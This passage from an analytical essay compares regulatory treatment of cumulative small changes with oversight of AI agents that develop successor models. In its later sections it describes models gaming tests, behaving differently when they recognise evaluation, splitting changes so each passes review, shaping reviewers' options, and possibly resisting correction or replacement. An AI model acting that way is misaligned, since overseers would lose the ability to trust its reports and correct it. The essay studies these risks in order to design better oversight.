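A nuclear plant's operator judges each change against the plant as earlier changes have left it, because the regulation treats the plant's safety report as already revised even if the operator hasn't yet filed the update. The NRC sensibly wanted later evaluations to rest on accurate information, but the rule lets operators move the baseline without approval.

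This baseline also moves when a plant becomes safer. Suppose one change lowers the calculated dose from 50 to 20 rem. The operator would then need approval to return to 50, even though that dose was previously acceptable, because the increase of 30 rem exceeds the 28 that the rule now allows. Some companies complained about this. For AI development it might be an advantage, because agents couldn't freely give up an improvement in honesty once the company had measured it.

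The rule also covers the methods operators use to calculate safety. NRC saw that an operator could otherwise change its analysis, update the safety report and then use the new analysis to justify a change that would have failed under the old one. Operators therefore need approval to depart from an established method, unless the results are essentially the same or more cautious, or NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. In the invented cycle, a similar rule would have stopped agents from dropping the noisy refusal test. They could have replaced it with a test at least as likely to reveal a loss of caution, which would then have been applied to the later rubric change.

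Judging several changes together can also hide problems. The NRC worried that one change's benefits might offset another's harm. Under the NEI draft, operators may combine changes that depend on each other or address the same issue, but must evaluate unrelated changes separately. They also can't justify more frequent accidents by making each one less harmful. Separate drift budgets for each behaviour would similarly prevent improvements in one from offsetting declines in another.

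NRC has a separate approach for changes that do need its approval. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, permits only small increases in risk and calls for operators to monitor the effects of changes. A draft of the guide quoted in NRC (1997) also required the cumulative effect of increases to be small. The guide measures risk for the whole plant, using estimates such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core, so NRC's reviewers can consider how earlier changes have affected the total risk as well as the size of the latest change.

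But the guide excludes changes that operators make without NRC approval under 10 CFR 50.59. In 1999, some companies asked to use its numbers for those changes. NRC refused, partly because the guide covers severe accidents beyond those that 10 CFR 50.59 addresses. The guide therefore accounts for cumulative risk only from the changes that already get the most scrutiny. An AI company would make the same mistake if it kept a drift budget for the decisions people approve and left out the thousands that agents make alone.

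There is also no simple public measure of how much margin operators have used. They must keep a written evaluation of every change and report at least every 24 months, with a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation. The rule doesn't require a running total of margin used since the plant was licensed, although someone could compare old and new safety reports. In 2016, NEI recommended that plants drop their formal margin-management programmes, which it considered redundant because other tools already identified and resolved problems with margins. That may be true, but dropping the programmes makes the long-term effect of small changes harder for outsiders to see.

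The rule may soon become more permissive. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the NRC proposed in July to let operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal. Operators with an acceptable programme for validating their methods could also make some changes to those methods without the review now required. This would make it easier to adopt better models but weaken the protection against changing the method first and the plant afterwards.

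Nuclear engineers can express the consequences of many different changes as a radiation dose, and the law sets a limit in the same unit. They can therefore count a new valve and a new ventilation system against the same limit. This common measure covers only part of the assessment, because the NRC doesn't require calculations and engineers often judge the likelihood of a malfunction qualitatively. AI developers have neither a common unit nor an agreed limit for changes to a model's values. A company could set a minimum score for refusals, but it couldn't say how large a gain in honesty would offset a drop in that score.

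### Medicines: when each new drug may be slightly worse

In a *non-inferiority trial*, researchers test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. They choose the largest acceptable loss of benefit, called the margin, before the trial begins. Such trials are useful when giving patients a placebo would be unethical, or when the new drug is cheaper or easier to take. But if each newly approved drug becomes the comparison for the next, the benefit could shrink with every approval, which statisticians call *biocreep*.

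Suppose a drug cures 20 more patients in every 100 than a placebo, and each new drug must keep at least half of its predecessor's benefit. The second drug could cure as few as 10 extra patients, the third five and the fourth two or three. If researchers compared every new drug with the original instead, each would have to cure at least 10 extra patients, though statistical errors would occasionally let a weaker drug pass.

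In *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of these trials under different assumptions about the new drugs and the choice of comparison. Biocreep was rare unless the existing drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. For example, an antibiotic may become less effective as bacteria become resistant. A new drug that merely matches it may then have little benefit, even though it passes the trial.

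Soonawala and colleagues (2010) pooled the results of many non-inferiority trials and found that the new treatments were, on average, about as effective as the standard ones. This suggests that new treatments have no strong general tendency to be worse. But an average over separate trials can't show whether a particular line of drugs got worse over successive approvals, and companies may not publish failed trials.

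The burden of proof also helps to prevent biocreep. In a typical trial, researchers must show with high confidence that any loss is smaller than the margin, so a drug that is worse by the full margin has only about a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Uncertainty therefore counts against the new drug. The new rubric in the invented cycle passed because trial runs showed no shift larger than chance, so uncertainty worked in its favour.

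The company could reverse that burden. Suppose it required 95 percent confidence intervals to rule out a fall in refusals of more than half a point, and results varied by half a point between random seeds. Even a harmless rubric edit would need about eight training runs with the old wording and eight with the new to have a 50 percent chance of passing. Testing 1,000 decisions this way would take about 16,000 runs, so the requirement would be practical only for important decisions or large batches.

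Drug regulators can usually measure outcomes that matter directly, such as deaths or cures, and a line of drugs may have only a few generations in several decades. A model's refusal rate is a less direct measure of what the company cares about. It can also lose its meaning, as an old antibiotic loses its effect, because a score that once indicated caution may no longer do so if later models are better at recognising tests.

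### Medical devices: comparison with the last cleared version

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through its 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. Under 21 CFR 807.81, the maker needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the device's intended use.

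FDA's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device*, tells makers to compare a changed device with the version FDA most recently cleared. A company that has made nine small changes since that clearance must consider the tenth together with the other nine. Under the reactor rule, each change an operator makes without the regulator's approval becomes part of the baseline for the next. The device rule is the better model for AI development because changes that agents approve themselves wouldn't move the baseline.

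The baseline still moves whenever FDA clears a new version, and a maker can also base a new device on another company's. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one implant back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Its maker, DePuy, had recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. This single history shows how far a series of comparisons can lead from the devices at its start, though not how often such chains cause harm.

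Frequent updates would make this process slow for devices that use AI. In 2022, Congress gave FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets a maker carry out specified future changes without a new submission for each. FDA's guidance for AI devices recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The assessment should cover the effect of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

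An AI company could write a similar plan for a development cycle. It might let agents adjust the share of long conversations between 10 and 15 percent, name the tests that each new version must pass, and require a person to approve anything outside the plan. But a plan that names its tests in advance may leave out the behaviour that changes, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test. A device that looks for strokes on brain scans does have one, and doctors can establish which patients had strokes, so its maker can count missed strokes and false alarms.

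The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

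The Act's definition refers to a change in the singular and gives no formula for adding up small ones. A regulator could catch accumulated changes by comparing the current system with the one the provider originally assessed, but might miss them by looking only at the latest update. The test also applies too late for most of the decisions in the invented cycle, because agents make them before the successor is released. It also depends on legal compliance, so a model that still met the requirements could become noticeably less cautious without being substantially modified.

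### Environmental review: adding up separate projects

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions when those effects would be significant. Regulations that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978 also required agencies to consider cumulative impacts, including those of "individually minor but collectively significant" actions over time, whoever carried them out. They also barred agencies from making a significant project seem insignificant by dividing it into smaller parts.

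These two duties address different gaps in a rule that applies to each decision separately. If an agent replaced the 2,000 human-written demonstrations fifty at a time, the ban on splitting would require the company to treat the batches as one decision. The duty to assess cumulative effects would also cover a data filter and a rubric edit made independently by different agents.

The federal duty to assess cumulative effects became less clear in 2025, when the Council rescinded its regulations, including the definition of cumulative effects and the provision against splitting. The Act still requires agencies to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of a proposed action, but it doesn't separately require them to assess cumulative effects. Agencies now follow their own procedures, so what they must examine depends more on the agency.

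The Supreme Court also narrowed the scope of review in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a proposed 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah. The Court held that the agency reviewing the railway didn't have to assess the effects of separate projects, such as more drilling at one end and more refining at the other. It also told courts to give agencies substantial deference in deciding how far their studies should reach.

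European law retains a stronger version of the principle. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for exempting projects below certain sizes, including some peat extraction, from environmental assessment without accounting for their cumulative effect. Under such thresholds, every project of a certain type could escape assessment even if the projects together did serious damage. A rule that exempts every development decision below a fixed leverage score could have the same result.

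Environmental reviewers face a problem closer to that of AI developers than nuclear engineers do, because there is no common unit for a lost wetland, a noisier town and a rarer bird, so they describe each kind of effect separately. But the US National Environmental Policy Act governs only how an agency reaches its decision. An agency that has properly studied and disclosed a serious cumulative effect may still approve the project. An AI company that adopted only this approach would have to report how far its model had drifted, but no amount of drift would oblige it to stop.

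## What each kind of oversight catches, misses and costs

An AI company could have people approve risky decisions in advance, review the whole process at intervals, or do both. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes *control*, which happens before or during an act and aims to prevent failures, from *oversight*, which happens afterwards or consists of setting policy. Approving a decision in advance is control, and reviewing the resulting model is oversight. A drift budget combines the two, because people measure the effects of past decisions to decide whether agents may continue.

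### Two faults, three ways of working

In one version of the invented six-week cycle, an agent makes a single serious mistake. At decision 210, on day nine, it replaces the 2,000 human-written demonstrations with ones that an earlier model wrote. The new demonstrations tend to show a model going along with the user, which lowers refusals of dangerous requests by eight points. In the other version, each of the 1,000 decisions lowers refusals by only 0.02 points, but together they lower them by 20 points.

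As before, the noise in comparing two models is about 1.4 points, and a fall of 2.8 points sets off an alarm. The figures for human time are assumptions: half an hour for each decision that agents refer to a person, 12 minutes to audit one that they don't, and 16 hours (two people for a day) to review the whole process.

Suppose decisions need human approval only if they fail at least one of the three tests, as about 60 of the 1,000 do. People spend 30 hours on these and another 10 auditing 50 of the rest. The demonstrations fail the leverage test, so a person must approve them. Reading them might not reveal the habit, but training one model on the old set and another on the new would show a gap of about eight points. The reviewer rejects the change before it takes effect.

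The same reviewers can do almost nothing about the shared bias. The 940 decisions they don't approve lower the refusal rate by 18.8 percentage points, so it would fall from 91 to about 72 percent even if reviewers removed the bias from the other 60. Nobody approved this overall fall, although every individual approval has an owner. The audit doesn't help, because agents classified all 50 audited decisions correctly.

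Suppose agents make all 1,000 decisions without asking, but stop after every 200 so two people can compare the latest model with the starting one and read the list of changed data, tests and rubrics. The five reviews take 80 hours in total. By the first review, on day nine, the shared bias has lowered refusals by four points, which sets off the alarm about 80 percent of the time. If the alarm doesn't go off then, it almost certainly will at the second review, on day 17, because refusals have fallen by eight points.

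The faulty demonstrations do more damage here. They arrive ten decisions after the first review, so nobody notices them until day 17, after agents have made 190 more decisions. The comparison shows that refusals have fallen but not why. Finding the cause by repeatedly halving the list of 200 decisions requires training up to eight more models, and the company must then redo much of the later work or try to repair the model.

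False alarms add to the time required. A behaviour that hasn't changed will appear to have fallen by 2.8 points about 2.3 percent of the time. If the company tracks 20 behaviours through five reviews, it should expect about two false alarms per cycle. Each takes four hours, which brings the total to roughly 90 hours.

With both kinds of oversight, a person stops the demonstrations on day nine and the reviews find the bias by day 17.

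| | Approval of risky decisions | Whole-process review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty demonstrations | A person rejects them before they take effect | Reviewers find an eight-point fall eight days later | A person rejects them before they take effect |
| Shared bias | Nobody finds it, and refusals fall by about 20 points | Reviewers find it after a fall of four or eight points | Reviewers find it after a fall of four or eight points |
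| Human hours, if nothing is wrong | 40 | About 90 | About 130 |
| Who answers for the result | An owner for each approved decision, nobody for the total | Whoever signs the review, but nobody for single decisions | Owners for both |

The combination takes about three times as long as approval alone, but less than the 167 hours it would take people to spend ten minutes on every decision. It also gives the company a second chance when agents refer the wrong decisions. If an agent had added the demonstrations in 40 batches of 50, each lowering refusals by 0.2 points, every batch might have passed the three tests, but the next review would still have found most or all of the fall in refusals.

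In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, proposes measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. By this measure, approval in advance catches the demonstrations immediately but never catches the bias, while whole-process review takes between eight and 17 days to catch either.

Even together, the two kinds of oversight can miss a change that no test covers, or a much weaker bias. A bias of 0.002 points per decision would lower refusals by only two points in a cycle, too little to trigger the alarm. To detect the decline, the company would need to keep the same baseline for several cycles.

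### Human approval in practice

The 40-hour estimate assumes an attentive reviewer with few decisions to read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that assumption. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running many commands, and they approved 97 percent of these requests. Most were probably harmless. To see how people responded to a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

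The testers blocked that command only 13.6 percent of the time. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers blocked only six that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6 percent, hardly more than the check alone.

Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. A reviewer who sees ten decisions a week may well be more careful than someone clicking through 50 requests in one session. But a harmful rubric edit would be harder to spot than the commands in the test, which were plainly dangerous.

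Users rejected 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude presented, compared with 3 percent of single requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger. Even so, the gap suggests that people think harder about a proposal than about one of its steps. A company could therefore present related decisions together, so that a reviewer would see the dropped refusal test and the new rubric wording as one change.

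Automated checks can't fully replace people here. Claude Code automatically checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a slight loss of caution in a successor is none of these. Anthropic's automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. That is an improvement, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest.

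People may also become worse at reviewing. A reader commenting on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people can judge difficult work because they have done similar work. Once agents do that work, reviewers gradually lose that judgement, and nobody notices because the reviews continue as before. A company could slow this loss by having reviewers make some decisions themselves before seeing what an agent chose.

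Human review is also limited by how much people can read. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 automated researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as people could read. If computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, that ratio would reach about a million within four years.

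The three tests are meant to select the few decisions that need attention, but even a small fraction can be too many to review. If the invented company's agents made 100,000 decisions per cycle and still referred 6 percent of them, reviewers would need 3,000 hours, the full-time work of 12 or 13 people. Whole-process review after every 200 decisions would take even longer, because people would need 8,000 hours for the 500 reviews. Automated tests could make most of those comparisons and alert people only when a score fell. People would then read the lists of removed tests and changed rubrics less often, and might miss changes that the scores don't show.

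This workload gives people a reason to classify decisions as minor. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. People could weaken the safeguard without intending to, simply by sparing themselves interruptions.

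Agents could behave similarly if they learned that referring a decision delays their work. The 40 small batches of demonstrations are one example. If these were among the 940 decisions that agents kept, an audit of 50 decisions would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one batch. But an auditor who drew one batch would see only its 50 harmless-looking demonstrations, and might approve them unless the log linked them to the other 39 batches. Someone who doesn't benefit from faster work should therefore set the categories.

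### Objections to judging the whole process

Critics of process-level criteria can point out that these criteria act late, as they did with the faulty demonstrations. A real example of such a delay is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. At the invented company's pace, agents would have made about 2,700 more decisions in that time.

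thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concludes from the evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. These thresholds concern the risks of automated research and its pace, not drift in a model's values, but they show how long it can take to establish what a process has already done.

A company can shorten the delay by running its tests every night and limiting how many decisions agents may make between reviews. Neither measure helps when a single decision can do serious damage within a day. Such a decision needs approval in advance, which is the main reason to keep decision-level criteria as well.

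A comparison with a baseline also doesn't identify the decision at fault. Repeatedly halving the list of decisions can find a single bad one, but not a bias shared by many. To find which kind of decision contributed most to a shared bias, the company could train one model without the agents' data changes, another without their rubric edits, and so on.

A company can return to an earlier checkpoint without knowing what caused the drift, but if the same agents then made the decisions again, they would probably bring the bias back. To prevent that, the company would have to change the agents or their instructions, give some of the decisions to people or a different model, or add training that corrects the drift.

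A more serious problem is that a test score can stop reflecting what the test was meant to measure once developers use it to select or train models. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, observes that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Lermen cites measurements of Claude Mythos Preview in which internal probes detected this recognition in 29 percent of transcripts, although it appeared in the model's text in only about 1 percent. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly.

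Suppose a successor refuses 83 percent of dangerous requests in real use but 99 percent when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the test questions, it will score 91 percent, the same as the starting model. The comparison with the baseline would show no drift, although refusals in real use had fallen by eight points.

Developers can make this less likely by keeping some tests out of both training and checkpoint selection, sampling behaviour from real use, and comparing how often the old and new models recognise tests. None of these is foolproof, which is another reason to limit the number of decisions between reviews.

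Whole-process review may also leave nobody feeling responsible. The person who signs off on the total effect of 1,000 decisions can fairly say that he made none of them, and whoever set up each agent can say that that agent's choices had little effect. The company could make one person accountable for the total effect and give that person the power to stop the agents, much as senior managers are accountable for a training run under OpenAI's guidelines.

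That responsibility may still be nominal. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives the example of a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict what the kingdom will do should study the vizier. A reviewer is in a similar position to the king if agents choose which results to show her and which options to recommend.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Benjamin Boudreaux, describes "agenda control", in which people still choose but AI has shaped all their options. The change may feel like a convenience. Reviewers would have more real authority if they could see raw test results, pick their own samples and ask for options that the agents hadn't proposed.

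Finally, a fixed baseline could delay improvements, although exceeding the limit requires only a review, not a return to the old behaviour. Suppose the starting model wrongly refuses many harmless medical questions, and the agents' decisions reduce those refusals by five points. A limit of three points would stop the work, even though most people would welcome the change. Reviewers could then approve the change, record it as intended and let the agents continue, while keeping the original model for later comparisons.

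Human approval works less well when reviewers don't recognise an improvement. A successor might become more honest in a way that reviewers see only as bluntness, or handle a moral question better than they would. They might reject a change they would have endorsed after more thought. Letting agents approve such changes themselves would prevent these rejections, but it would also let through drift that the agents mistake for improvement. As long as nobody can reliably tell drift from improvement, it seems better to delay some improvements, since people can still adopt them later.

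### What different views of automation imply

How much these costs matter depends partly on how long people should expect to supervise AI research at all.

Redwood Research has set out a plan for eventually *deferring* to AI systems, which would do nearly all the work of building more capable and aligned successors, and would also manage other risks and make strategic decisions. Redwood considers this dangerous and strongly prefers getting more time for safety work. But if developers are in a great hurry and can't get more time, it thinks deference is probably the best strategy available. It recommends that they then defer to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee.

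The plan's main hope is that AI systems will reach a "Basin of Good Deference", where they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The first systems in the basin therefore wouldn't have to be perfect. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead, Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance that such systems would manage the risks at more than 90 percent. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but not about how it works or how hard it would be to reach.

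Accumulated decisions could be beneficial if each generation corrects some of its predecessor's faults, as in the earlier example where correction held drift near two points. If agents introduce more error than they correct, successors would move further from what people intended. A developer who plans to defer to agents should find out which is happening before doing so, because people may no longer be able to judge the results afterwards. The developer can test this by letting agents build several generations of a small model and comparing each with the first.

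People can support automating safety research without supporting giving up control. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, hopes to build a model that is as good as its human colleagues at alignment research and that they would trust to do it more than they trust themselves. He considers building such a model much easier than aligning an AI smarter than people. But he rejects the claim that AI developers silently agree on handing over control, according to thezvi's post on "handoverism".

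An article in Transformer compares the danger to a game of telephone, in which models train their successors and "check your work carefully" becomes "make your work look carefully checked". It says nobody has a good way to catch such drift. That is too pessimistic for behaviour that people can test reliably, such as the refusals that Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured. But it may well be right about this example, because it is hard to tell whether work was carefully checked or only made to look that way.

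Others want people to stay in control, with AI systems helping them monitor other AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a version of this view. In a statement quoted by thezvi, he rejects handing governance to AI and favours democratic control. Anthropic doesn't expect Claude to be able to safely build successive frontier models fully autonomously, without people who meaningfully supervise or understand the work. Amodei also says limits on such automation may be necessary because it could speed up AI progress beyond what people can control or adjust to.

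The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes monitoring to keep people in control and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. According to thezvi, he believes this will fail on the current path and requires a cap on the pace of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set one.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, and argues that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. If so, ordinary engineering practices such as audits and staged releases might also be enough to control cumulative drift, provided companies apply them to the development process as well as the product.

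Anyone who relies on human control with AI monitoring has the strongest reason to use both kinds of criteria and to compare the monitors with a fixed baseline, because the monitors can drift along with the models they check. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes oversight as a race in which people depend on AI to keep pace. If people fall behind, they may lose the tools they need to catch up.

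Commercial pressure could also erode human control. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* predicts that companies run by AI would operate faster than companies run by people, which would create strong incentives to give AI more power to decide. The invented company's 130 hours of human work per cycle would then look like an obvious cost to cut, especially after several cycles in which reviewers found nothing wrong.

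A third group doubts that either deference or monitoring can be made safe in time. Christiano calls the available fixes promising but partial, and thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if necessary. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He stresses that any such estimate is subjective, since there is no good model or set of past cases to base it on.

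Joe Benton, who recently left Anthropic, makes an argument closer to cumulative drift. In Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026), he says that nobody can oversee models at the scale on which companies now train them, and that if development continues at this pace, people won't see problems soon enough to fix them. thezvi goes further, saying that the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as doomed is not to build superintelligent AI.

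This group can also question whether companies will always be able to undo what they find. The comparison of regimes assumed that the invented company could return to a checkpoint on day 17. Lermen warns that a misaligned system far more capable than people might resist correction and prevent its own replacement, so reverting, retraining and pausing might no longer be possible. Present models can't prevent these steps, but a company that relies on late detection is assuming that later models won't be able to either.

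Slowing down doesn't reduce the drift from each decision. If nobody intervened, the invented company's 1,000 biased decisions would lower refusals by 20 points whether agents made them in six weeks or 12. But at the slower pace, agents would make only about 95 decisions on top of a fault that went unnoticed for eight days, instead of 190. Reviewers would also have twice as long to run comparisons and repair what they found, but the slowdown would reduce the drift only if they used that time.
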